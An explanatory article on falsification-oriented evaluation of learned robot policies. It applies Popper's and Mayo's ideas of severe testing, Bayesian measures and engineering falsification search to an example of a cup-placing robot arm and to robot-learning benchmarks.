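# Falsification-Oriented Evaluation of Learned Policies

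## Trained policies and the two ways of testing them

Falsification-oriented evaluation is a way of testing learned policies, the trained rules by which a robot, driving system, game player or software agent chooses actions from its observations. The tester treats the claim that a policy works as a provisional theory, identifies where the policy would most likely fail if the claim were false, and tests it there. The approach combines an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper with search techniques from control engineering.

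Suppose an engineer uses human demonstrations to train a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it on a tray. She runs the arm 100 times on the table where she trained it, and the cup ends up on the tray 95 times. The arm may have learned to put cups on trays, or it may have learned something narrower that looks the same on this table. She can't tell which from these 95 successes.

### What training produces

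The arm's policy receives a camera image and the joint angles and returns the next small movement, repeating this until the task ends. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ is a long list of adjustable numbers. Robot policies today are mostly neural networks, so $\theta$ holds the strengths of the connections between many simple computing units. Engineers train a policy by adjusting these numbers, and they have two main ways of doing so.

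In imitation learning, a person shows the task. Someone steers the arm with a joystick or keyboard while a computer records, at every moment, the situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the person chose. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, an algorithm then looks for the numbers that bring the policy's output $f(s, \theta)$ closest to the recorded actions, on average over all $M$ recorded pairs:

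$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the gap between the person's action and the policy's. The algorithm computes which small change in $\theta$ would shrink the average gap fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The arm tries movements, partly at random, and a program scores each attempt with a reward, such as 1 if the cup stands on the tray and 0 otherwise. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one large family of these methods as a formal version of trial and error, in which the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers that of actions that led to low reward.

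Either way, the engineer ends up with a list of numbers, and reading them won't tell her whether the arm looks for the tray. A hand-written controller would contain a line of code that finds the tray's position, and a colleague could check that line. The training score doesn't settle the question either, because it can't distinguish between rules that agree on the training data. Suppose the tray stood in the same spot in every demonstration. "Carry the cup to the tray" and "carry the cup to a point 40 centimetres right of the base" then call for the same movement at every recorded moment. Both rules have the same average gap, and nothing in the data favours the one the engineer intended. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, count this lack of interpretability among the well-known weaknesses of neural robot policies, along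 with poor performance in situations unlike the training data.

A small average gap does not even guarantee success on the training table, because it is measured only in situations that the person reached. When the arm acts on its own, a slightly wrong movement takes it off the demonstrated path, where its next movement may be worse, and the errors build up. This mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the arm reaches is called covariate shift, and it is one reason the engineer has to run the arm and watch.

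### Ordinary evaluation

A trial is one run of the arm from a starting situation to an end; many papers call it an episode or a rollout. Its test condition is the set of settings that the tester can choose, such as the position of the cup, the lighting or the wording of an instruction. In ordinary evaluation, the tester samples conditions much as they varied in training, runs the policy, and reports the share of trials that succeeded.

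Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call this success rate the dominant metric in robot learning, but complain that papers often report it with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. The definition of success matters because evaluators can score the same trial differently. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over, two scored the trial as a failure and the third as a success.

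The method is popular for good reasons. The tester needs no theory of what the policy learned, only a way to set up trials and count outcomes. In simulation, she can also repeat trials exactly and give every policy the same ones. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, tested fourteen policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases, so no policy could score higher by drawing easier ones. Each pair consists of a basic case and a version in which the scene changes.

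Physical trials cost more, and researchers typically compare robot manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 of them, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is only 83.2%, and that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each. By the same kind of calculation, the cup arm's 95 successes in 100 trials put its true success rate between about 89% and 98%.

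That interval describes the arm only under the mix of conditions from which the engineer sampled. Write $S(c)$ for the probability that the arm succeeds in condition $c$, and $D$ for the mix. The success rate estimates

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[S(c)],$$

an average in which each condition weighs as much as it is common. If the cup stands near the left edge in 2% of the trials, an arm that fails there every single time loses two percentage points. A condition that never comes up, such as a tray on the other side of the table, costs nothing at all. Running more trials narrows the interval around $p$ and leaves this problem where it was.

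In their own laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues trained a pair of robot arms to fold a T-shirt. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four fixed starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, they ran two more trials from each arrangement, and all eight failed, including four from arrangements in which the policy had never failed before. If the success rate were still 65%, eight independent trials would all fail in about one of every 4,400 sets of eight, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The earlier score was accurate for the lab before the reorganisation, but the researchers suspected that conditions had since changed in some way.

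A success rate is still useful. If the cup arm will only be used on the table where it was trained, with the tray in the same place, its owner needs to know that it succeeds 95% of the time there.

### Testing where the arm should fail

The other way of testing starts from the suspicion that the arm learned less than the engineer thinks. She asks what it could have learned that would still produce 95 successes. It may, for example, have learned a motion that always ends at the tray's original position. If so, it should leave the cup on the bare table when she moves the tray by 20 centimetres, whereas an arm that locates the tray should follow it. She will learn more about this from a handful of trials with the tray moved than from another thousand on the old layout, where both explanations predict the same result.

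Robot policies do fail in this way. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0.0%. They still made the grasping motion when the target was replaced with an irrelevant object, and their output did not change when the instructions were garbled. The paper concludes that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts.

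*RageVLA* (2026), a later study using the same benchmark, shows which changes cause the collapse. Strong models score close to zero when the objects move or the task changes. Scores fall much less when objects look different or instructions are reworded, because the layout and the task stay the same and a replayed movement still ends in the right place. An average over all the changes therefore makes these models look better than they are, even on a benchmark designed to expose memorisation. With the cup arm, too, painting the cup red would make the test different from training, but the engineer would learn almost nothing about whether the arm finds the tray.

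The reasoning behind such tests is Popper's, who set it out for science in general in 1934. Popper held that theories are guesses. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, while one black swan, once observers accept the report of it, refutes the claim. A theory that survives severe testing earns the label "corroborated", which, as the philosopher John Norton puts it in *Popper anti inductivism*, means simply that it has survived. Another philosopher, Deborah Mayo, stresses in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that Popper kept corroboration apart from confirmation, and that he regarded observations as open to testing too. That is why a counterexample has to be an accepted one. For the cup arm, Popper's terms and a few from testing practice work out like this:

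| Term | Meaning | For the cup arm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test: what the policy will do, in which range of conditions, and how reliably | It puts the cup on the tray in at least 90% of trials, wherever the tray stands on this table |
| Rival explanation | Another account of what the policy learned that fits its past successes but predicts failure in some new condition | It carries the cup to the tray's old spot |
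| Severe test | A test that the claim would probably fail if it were false | Trials with the tray moved |
| Refutation | An accepted, repeatable result that contradicts the claim | With the tray moved, the cup lands on the bare table again and again |
| Corroboration | The standing a claim earns by surviving severe tests, which is not a probability that it is true | The cup reaches the tray at each new spot |
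| Failure search | An automatic procedure that looks for test conditions in which the policy fails | A program varies tray, cup and lighting in a simulator |
| Empty search | A failure search that ends without finding a failure | The program uses up its simulations and every cup is on a tray |

### Two meanings of "falsification"

Engineers use the word falsification more narrowly, for the search for an input that makes a system break a formal requirement, meaning one precise enough for a computer to check. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as finding

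$$x \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \notin \psi,$$

where $x$ is a series of disturbances in the surroundings, $f(x)$ is the course of events that follows, and $\psi$ is the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an easy case, a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. If the driver's input is full throttle at first and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, a near miss. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, and that input is a counterexample.

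This usage arose in control engineering as a counterpart to verification, the attempt to prove that a system meets its requirement in every possible run. No general procedure can decide this for machines that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, except in the simplest cases. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Hybrid Systems*, instead used motion planning, the robotics technique for finding a path to a goal, to find paths into unsafe states. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, write that the word "verification" often suggests that the system probably has the desired property. They use "falsification" because they presume that it does not. Their example is a bouncing ball and a small region that it must not enter. They found three violations in 100,000 random simulations, which took about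 21 minutes. A directed search, with the number of bounces fixed at five, found one within two seconds.

Presuming that the property fails is close to Popper's attitude, but falsification in one sense can happen without the other. Popper's sense is a stance towards a claim, and the engineer can act on it without a computer by sliding the tray across the table by hand. The engineering sense is a procedure, which can run without any idea of what the policy might have learned. A program that varies the lighting for a week while the tray stays in its old place is falsification in the engineering sense, but it doesn't test the suspicion about the tray. The procedure may also find a failure that doesn't refute the claim. One trial that ends with the cup on the floor violates the requirement "the cup ends on the tray", but it hardly contradicts the claim that the arm succeeds nine times in ten,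 which already allows for the five failures the engineer saw in her first hundred trials.

Still, the procedure can help an engineer who is trying to refute her claim. Once she has stated the claim and her suspicion, she can have a program search the whole range of tray positions, cup positions and lighting for the combinations that come closest to failure, including many that she would not have thought to try. The methods in Corso and colleagues' survey treat the system under test as a black box, so the tester must be able to run it but does not have to understand how it works. This suits a learned policy, because the engineer cannot interpret its parameters anyway.

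## Why a passed test counts only if the policy could have failed it

The claim that the cup arm never misses, wherever the tray stands on the table, covers more tray positions than anyone will ever try. Popper's point about swans therefore applies to it. We can validly deduce that the claim is false from a single miss, but we can't deduce that it is true from any number of successes.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past cases cannot justify a general conclusion. Popper agreed but denied that scientists need such a justification. In his account, they make a guess, work out what would contradict it, and then look for that.

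Claims about policies are rarely as strict as "never misses". If the engineer claims a success rate of at least 90%, no single failure contradicts her. Popper met the same difficulty with statistical laws in science. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* quotes his answer, which was to treat such a law as falsified when people can reproduce the deviation from it. An arm with a true success rate of 90% fails four or more of ten independent trials only about 1.3% of the time. If the engineer sees that many failures at one tray position, and sees them again when she repeats the ten trials, she has good reason to give up the claim. Her rejection doesn't rest on logic alone, though, because she had to choose how improbable a result must be before she rejects the claim. She also has to assume that the camera and the gripper were working, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem problem. A weaker asymmetry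 remains, since repeatable failure at one position is enough to reject a claim about all positions, while success at a hundred positions leaves the others open.

### Cheap confirmations and risky predictions

Logic explains why successes never prove a claim, but not why some should count for more than others. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his answer to Vienna in 1919, where he helped the psychologist Alfred Adler in his work with children. Popper once told him about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, which attributes behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

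Popper was troubled that any behavior could be read as confirming Adler's theory, so no case could count against it. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian would say that the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, so that stars near the Sun's edge should appear slightly shifted outwards. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition tested this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the plates with photographs of the same stars at night. It found the shift. The risk in this prediction impressed Popper. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory, and everyone before Einstein would have expected that result. (He admitted in a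 footnote that this was a slight oversimplification, because older physics could yield about half of the effect.) He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not hold the theory would have expected to fail.

Unlike Adler's theory, the claim about the cup arm is easy to imagine refuting. Yet the engineer can collect confirmations for it just as easily. With the tray in its old place, she will record a success whichever rule the arm has learned, so her test can't refute the claim. *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* proposes applying Popper's criterion to inquiries instead of theories, so that the test is what should run a grave risk. Mayo calls agreement that comes too easily "bad evidence, no test".

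A prediction is riskier the more outcomes it rules out. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on exactly three days next month. Another predicts rain only on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A month of thirty days has about 1.07 billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast is correct in 4,060 of them and the second in only one, so the second forecaster deserves far more credit if she is right.

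Popper reserved "corroborating evidence" for the result of a serious but unsuccessful attempt to refute a theory. In a 1994 passage that Mayo (2006) quotes at the start of *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, he asks for tests that come from "trying to find faults where these might be expected", given everything the tester already knows. The engineer knows that the tray never moved during the demonstrations and that other policies have collapsed when LIBERO's objects moved, so she has reason to expect a fault when the tray moves.

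### Popper's measure of severity

Popper also tried to put a number on severity. In the version he published in 1963, the severity of a test is

$$S(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e \mid h,b)}{p(e \mid b)}.$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis under test, $e$ is the result that would support it, and $b$ is the background knowledge, meaning everything the tester takes for granted during the test. The numerator is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true. The denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. When the hypothesis implies the result with certainty, the numerator is 1 and the severity is $1/p(e \mid b)$, so a test is more severe when its favourable result would be more surprising without the hypothesis. A success with the tray in its old place is expected even without the hypothesis, so the ratio stays close to 1.

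The denominator is hard to estimate because it is the probability of success without assuming the claim is true. To work it out, the engineer has to weigh every other rule the arm might have learned, including rules she hasn't thought of. Popper also argued that universal laws have a logical probability of zero. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) shows that, if he was right, nobody can apply his related formula for degree of corroboration. An engineer can avoid this problem by giving a claim about one arm and one table a probability above zero, but Popper rejected this way of reasoning.

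Popper warned that his formula measures corroboration only if the evidence comes from sincere efforts to refute the hypothesis, and he held that nobody can formalise sincerity. But even a sincere engineer can run a test that would miss a fault in the policy.

### Mayo's version and her charge against Popper

Mayo's account makes severity a property of the test and leaves the tester's state of mind out of it. She asks us to imagine a student, Isaac, and the claim that he is ready for college. A high score on an exam at the level of sixth or seventh grade is poor evidence, because students who are not ready would get one too. A high score on an exam covering the last two years of high school is good evidence if it is practically impossible for an unprepared student to do so well. In Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, the requirement has two parts:

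- the claim agrees with the data;
- with high probability, the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false.

The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of the 1996 book in which Mayo developed the idea, writes the second part as a formula. With slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{severity} = P\big(d(T_{\neg H}, H) > d(e, H)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how badly a result fits the claim $H$, $e$ is the result that the tester obtained, and $T_{\neg H}$ is the result that the same test would produce if $H$ were false. The review distinguishes severity from the statistician's "power", the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis. A tester can calculate power before running anything, whereas severity also depends on how well the claim did.

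Suppose the arm succeeds in nine of ten trials with the tray at new spots. An arm with a true success rate of 50% there would do worse than that 98.9% of the time, so the claim that this arm's rate is above 50% has passed a severe test. An arm with a true rate of 80% would do worse only 62% of the time, so the same ten trials are weak evidence for a rate above 80%. How severe a test is depends on the specific claim being tested and the specific way that claim could be false.

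Mayo argues that Popper could not explain why surviving severe tests gives anyone a reason to rely on a theory. Popper recommended preferring the theory that has best survived criticism. As Mayo reconstructs his conditions, a theory survives a test if it fits the result and no existing rival predicts that result. But a rival that nobody has thought of might predict it equally well. The first explanation anyone proposes has no existing rivals, so it counts as the best tested even if it has hardly been tested. To justify relying on a surviving theory, Popper would have to claim that his tests would probably have exposed it if it were false. That claim is about the reliability of a method and goes beyond the results so far, so Popper could not defend it after rejecting induction. Mayo calls this a "bait and switch" because readers agree that theories should survive severe tests and are then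 given tests that may be unable to find errors.

Mayo directs much of the chapter at Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who defended Popper in 1999. Musgrave held that surviving our best criticism is a good reason to believe a theory, though not a reason for the theory itself. Asked to justify this rule, he said that it passes by its own standard, and that every general rule about reasonable belief has to be defended in a circle. He conceded that a similar circle would support the rule "believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave". Mayo answers that we can often check a method without assuming it. A directory of books in print is trustworthy because its editors check carefully with publishers, not because it lists itself, and anyone can look into how carefully they check.

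An engineer can check whether her test would expose an arm that replays one motion by programming an arm that way, moving the tray, and watching. If the programmed arm fails nearly every time, she has evidence that her test catches this fault. She is assuming that the test will work tomorrow as it did today, and a strict Popperian could object to that. But anyone who uses a policy makes assumptions of this kind, and I see no way for an evaluation to be useful in practice without them.

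### What a pass does to belief

Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief and update it on evidence by Bayes' theorem. They can use Popper's ratio directly, because the theorem says that belief in $h$ after the result equals belief before it multiplied by that ratio:

$$p(h \mid e,b) = p(h \mid b) \times \frac{p(e \mid h,b)}{p(e \mid b)}.$$

Suppose the engineer gives her claim about the arm a probability of one half and considers two tests, each a set of trials. In the easy test, the tray stays in its old place, and she thinks the arm will pass with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. In the hard test, the tray is moved, and she thinks those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.15. Before the easy test, her probability of a pass is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.925$. A pass therefore multiplies her probability for the claim by $0.95/0.925$,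 or about 1.03. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass if the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a pass if the claim is false | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Overall probability of a pass | 0.925 | 0.525 |
| Popper's ratio for a pass | 1.03 | 1.71 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Probability that the test exposes a false claim | 0.10 | 0.85 |

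A Bayesian and a Popperian would both choose the hard test. Van Dongen and colleagues rate a test in advance by its expected evidential value. For each possible result, they take the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. They then average the absolute value of its logarithm, weighting each result by its overall probability. With natural logarithms, the easy test scores 0.10 and the hard test 1.96. *Popper's severity of test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing* (2009) likewise finds striking similarities between Popper's measure of severity and a model in which people choose tests by the information they expect to gain.

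Bayesians share Popper's preference for claims that rule out many outcomes. Van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of the first treatment below 50% and that of the second above 50%. A specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. In the imagined data, a quarter of patients recover under the first treatment and three quarters under the second, which fits both hypotheses perfectly. Compared with a model that allows any pair of rates, the specific hypothesis has a Bayes factor of 4.37 with only four patients per treatment, while the vague one has a Bayes factor of 3.89 with twenty.

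The engineer could make up for an easy test by repeating it if the passes were independent, so that a false claim had a new 10% chance of being exposed each time. Each easy pass would then have a Bayes factor of $0.95/0.90$, and 34 in a row would together outweigh the factor of 6 from one hard pass. But repetition does not expose an arm that replays one motion. With the tray in its old place, that arm passes as often as an arm that finds the tray, so the Bayes factor between the two stays at 1 however many times the test is repeated.

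### Where Bayesians and Mayo part ways

The disagreement begins after the test, over how to assess its result. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis made it, not on how the tester obtained it. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that a test's severity doesn't change the Bayesian assessment of its result, and they treat severity as a matter of choosing the hypotheses and designing the experiment. Mayo replies that a procedure can make impressive results easy to get, and that this changes their value as evidence.

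Suppose the engineer trains twenty policies, runs each on 100 trials, and reports the best, which succeeded 90 times. That result is about 39 times as probable under a true success rate of 90% as under one of 80%. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, this is "very strong" evidence, and the factor is 39 whether she tried one policy or twenty. Mayo would ask how often the whole procedure produces such a winner when every policy has a true rate of 80%. One such policy reaches 90 successes by luck about 0.6% of the time. With twenty, the chance that at least one does so is about 11%. A Bayesian can answer that if good policies are rare, the engineer should have started with a lower belief in each one. For Mayo, the problem remains that the selection weakened the test, however plausible the claim was to begin with. In practice, the engineer can satisfy both by running the winner on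 fresh trials.

The two sides also answer different questions. If the engineer starts with a belief of 0.95, an easy pass leaves it at 0.95, even though the test barely checked the claim. If she starts at 0.05, a hard pass raises it only to 0.24, even though the test would have exposed a false claim 85% of the time. Mayo makes the same point about Isaac. If he comes from a suburb where 95% of students are ready for college, even a low score can leave a fairly high probability that he is ready, but he has not passed a severe test. A new policy seldom has a population of similar policies to supply such a starting figure, which is a practical reason to report the test's severity alongside any final belief.

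Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's severity measure ignores context. In one of her examples, a plant discharges cooling water that should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and an average of 153 would be an emergency. The sample mean is 152, with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true mean exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16. They point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, when a reading of 152 would call for action. The example shows that an operator can't decide what to do from severity alone. But 152 is weak evidence for a mean above 153 in both cases. If the water normally averaged 100 degrees, the operator should act because 152 is already alarming.

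Mayo's objection about missing rivals matters more in practice for testing policies. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite, but one swan barely tests the 90% figure. Similarly, a pass with the tray moved can eliminate the rule "go to the old spot" without counting against the rule "go to the brightest object on the table". If the engineer considered only the first rule when she put the probability of a false pass at 0.15, that figure may be too low, and her belief of 0.86 may be too high.

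### Are held-out tests already severe?

Defenders of ordinary evaluation can use this last point in their favor. In a held-out test, the engineer draws test conditions at random from the same mix as the training conditions, but uses none that the policy trained on. Suppose she claims that the arm's average success rate over this mix is at least 90%, and she requires 90 successes in 100 trials. An arm with a true average of 80% would pass only about 0.6% of the time. The test would expose that shortfall more than 99% of the time, which makes it severe by Mayo's definition. The engineer did not have to list any rivals, because the calculation depends only on the arm's average success rate, whatever rule it learned. Popper had no comparable protection against rivals that nobody has thought of.

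Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from data works, supports this argument up to a point. Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, considers a learner that has to sort situations into two classes. He calls the set of rules from which it may choose a theory. Twenty situations can be labelled in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways, and a theory is falsifiable to the extent that none of its rules fits most of these labellings. Balduzzi proves that

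$$\text{predictive risk} \le 1 - \text{falsifiability}.$$

Predictive risk is the gap between how well the learner's best strategy predicts and how well the theory could have explained the same data in hindsight. If the theory contains a rule for every possible labelling, its falsifiability is zero and the bound on predictive risk is 1, which guarantees nothing. Such a theory can fit any labelling perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner will predict well.

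What a good record supports depends on whether every case is assumed to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, past accuracy together with falsifiability gives a guarantee about future accuracy, which Balduzzi calls "quantifiable confirmation". Without it, the learner can still do about as well as its theory would have done in hindsight, but nobody can say in advance how good that will be. Balduzzi gives the example of a billion zeros followed by a billion coin flips, where a predictor's error rate on the first billion is no guide to its error rate on the second. He concludes that learning theory supports Popper's rejection of confirmation, and that inferring the future from the past requires added assumptions. His theorems do not transfer directly to the cup arm, because they concern two-way classification and a robot's movements also affect what it observes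 next. The held-out calculation still depends on a fixed distribution, because it treats each trial as a draw from the same mix.

The held-out test is severe for the claim that the arm succeeds at least 90% of the time on average over the sampled conditions, but people who deploy an arm usually rely on a wider claim, such as that it succeeds wherever the tray stands. If the tray never moved in the sampled conditions, an arm could replay one motion and succeed 95% of the time with the tray in that place. The wider claim is false of this arm, yet it has about a 98.9% chance of reaching 90 successes in 100 trials. The test therefore has only about a 1% chance of exposing this fault, although it has a better than 99% chance of exposing an average of 80%. Mayo says more generally that good performance over many uses is necessary for severity but not sufficient, and that drawing conclusions about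 the specific claim remains a separate job even as performance becomes more important in machine learning.

The defender can reply that the engineer should sample more widely. If she places the tray at random across the table, a held-out test becomes a severe test of average performance over those positions, and it still protects against rules she has not imagined. This is good advice, but it helps only with conditions she thinks to vary. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy stopped working in their reorganised laboratory, they suspected that some condition had changed, but they had not known beforehand to vary it.

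## Stating what a policy claims so that it can be refuted

The same hundred trials severely tested one claim about the cup arm and barely tested another. The engineer therefore has to decide which claim to test before she can choose a test. Popper's method starts from a theory, but training produces only a list of numbers. She could treat the policy as the theory or write a theory about it.

### Is a policy a theory?

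Popper's later work supports treating the policy as a theory. He came to see scientific theories as a continuation of the organs and behaviour of living things, which he regarded as tentative adaptations to their surroundings. *Searching for the Searchlight Theory* describes his view that an organism acquires its dispositions by starting with an expectation or a problem, trying several solutions, and discarding those that fail. Popper applied this scheme to amoebae as well as to scientists, so an organism doesn't need language to have something like a theory.

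A policy resembles such a disposition because its behaviour, like an animal's, fits some surroundings and not others. An arm that carries every cup to a point 40 centimetres right of its base will succeed on tables where the tray is there and fail on others. If the engineer used reinforcement learning, the behaviour also came about by trial and error.

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, develop a similar comparison for networks trained on labelled examples. They read the rule that a network has learned as a collection of universal statements, one for each possible input, of the form "anything with these features has this label". On this reading, training is a series of refutations. If $R_n(h)$ is the average error of a rule $h$ on the $n$ training examples, the algorithm gives up its current rule $h_k$ for a new one when

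$$R_n(h_{k+1}) < R_n(h_k),$$

and Buchholz and Raidl count $h_k$ as falsified. They point to other parallels too. Engineers keep the network's layout fixed during training, as astronomers take the theory of the telescope for granted while using one. Averaging over many examples prevents a single faulty one from deciding the matter. The algorithm also tends to settle on small connection strengths, which they compare to Popper's preference for simple hypotheses. The comparison is somewhat idealised, because practical training algorithms estimate the error from a few examples at a time and often take steps that increase it.

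Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge that scientists design experiments to collect new evidence against a theory, whereas the algorithm reuses the same data at every step. This matters for the cup arm because no number of comparisons on the demonstrations will refute the rule that ignores the tray.

It is also unclear what the arm's statements would be about. In behavioural cloning, the labels are a person's movements, so the policy would be a theory of how that person steers. The theory could be nearly right and the cup could still miss the tray. Reinforcement learning has no labels to predict.

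In *Machine Guessing*, Miller (2018) defends Popper's philosophy against writers who think that successful learning programs show induction to be sound. He denies that machine learning has any bearing on Popper's philosophy. He argues that any set of observations can be generalised in countless ways, so a program must follow some procedure for choosing among the possible generalisations, and that procedure is a guess about what will suit the task. In his view, experience can eliminate a general hypothesis but cannot supply one. Miller grants that learning machines may be "an impressive engineering feat", but he considers them "devoid of methodological significance".

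The engineer has to test her arm whether or not training resembles science. If Buchholz and Raidl are right that it does, the arm has only survived comparisons on the demonstrations. If Miller is right, it is the product of a guess about how to generalise.

A more basic objection to calling the policy a theory is that a policy doesn't assert anything. It produces movements, which are neither true nor false. People judge a tool by its usefulness, and an arm that drops one cup in twenty may be good enough for plastic cups but useless for porcelain.

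Popper held that nobody can refute an instrument. He gave the example of engineers who load an airframe until it breaks. They are testing a theory about the frame so that others can use it within safe limits, not trying to reject every frame that breaks. He also pointed out that an astronomer who believes Newton's theory is false will still calculate with it wherever it is accurate enough.

The same distinction applies to the cup arm. The engineer tests a claim about the policy, which she has to write down herself because training does not supply it. If the claim is false, the arm can still do everything it could before, but she has learned that it works in a narrower range of conditions than she thought.

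### The four parts of a claim

A refutable claim must make clear which results would contradict it. For a policy, this means stating the behaviour, the range of conditions, the required reliability, and the rule for judging success. So far the engineer has claimed a success rate of at least 90%. Suppose a café wants to buy the arm but needs 95%.

| Part | What the engineer writes | Wording that is too vague to test |
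|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The arm picks up the cup and puts it on the tray without help | It handles cups |
| Range of conditions | One empty cup of the kind used in training stands upright, and the tray lies flat, anywhere on this table within the arm's reach and at least 10 cm apart. The ceiling lights are on and the table is otherwise clear | Normal conditions |
| Required reliability | At least 95% of trials, for every such placement of cup and tray | It is reliable |
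| Rule for judging success | Within 60 seconds, the cup stands upright on the tray and the gripper has let go. The cup is still standing five seconds later. Any other outcome is a failure | The cup ends up on the tray |

The claim must also identify the policy. If the engineer retrains the arm, the policy changes, and results from the old version no longer test a claim about the new one.

The word "every" in the third row has a large effect on what a tester may do. With $S(c)$ again standing for the probability of success in condition $c$, the engineer could mean either of two things:

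$$S(c) \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the range}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[S(c)] \ge 0.95.$$

Suppose the arm always fails when the tray is in one corner, which accounts for 4% of the placements in the mix $D$, and succeeds everywhere else. Its average success rate is 96%, so the claim about the average is true but the claim about every placement is false. A tester who suspects the corner can refute the claim about every placement by running trials there. If the engineer had claimed only an average, she could fairly reply that those trials were unrepresentative of $D$.

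In the shirt-folding experiments of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, success depended heavily on how the shirt was arranged at the start, which the average success rates did not show. They ran each of two policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. The first policy succeeded in 72% of trials overall and the second in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but from the other two, the first succeeded in only three of ten trials and the second in five. The overall rates would badly mislead a buyer whose shirts usually lay in one of those two arrangements.

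A vague range can protect a claim from any result. Suppose the engineer writes "in normal conditions", and the arm misses when the tray is near the edge of the table. She can say that trays are not normally so close to the edge. If the arm misses again in the evening, she can say that the light was unusually dim. Each reply may be reasonable, but if she decides what is normal after seeing the result, she can count every failure as evidence that conditions were abnormal. Like Adler's theory, her claim can then accommodate any case.

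She can avoid this without making the range wide. If she specifies that "the tray is within five centimetres of its original spot", anyone with a ruler can check whether a failed trial fell inside that range.

### How many failures refute a claim of 95%?

For claims like this one, which a single miss doesn't contradict, Popper required a reproducible deviation. He also required a reproducible effect when testing universal statements, but Buchholz and Raidl observe that he never said what counts as one.

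The engineer can fill this gap with a rejection rule that she fixes before the trials. Suppose she decides to run 40 independent trials at one placement and to reject the claim if six or more fail. If the true success rate there is exactly 95%, the number of failures $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{40-k} \approx 0.014.$$

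She would therefore reject a true claim at most 1.4% of the time, since an arm with a success rate above 95% would fail six times even less often.

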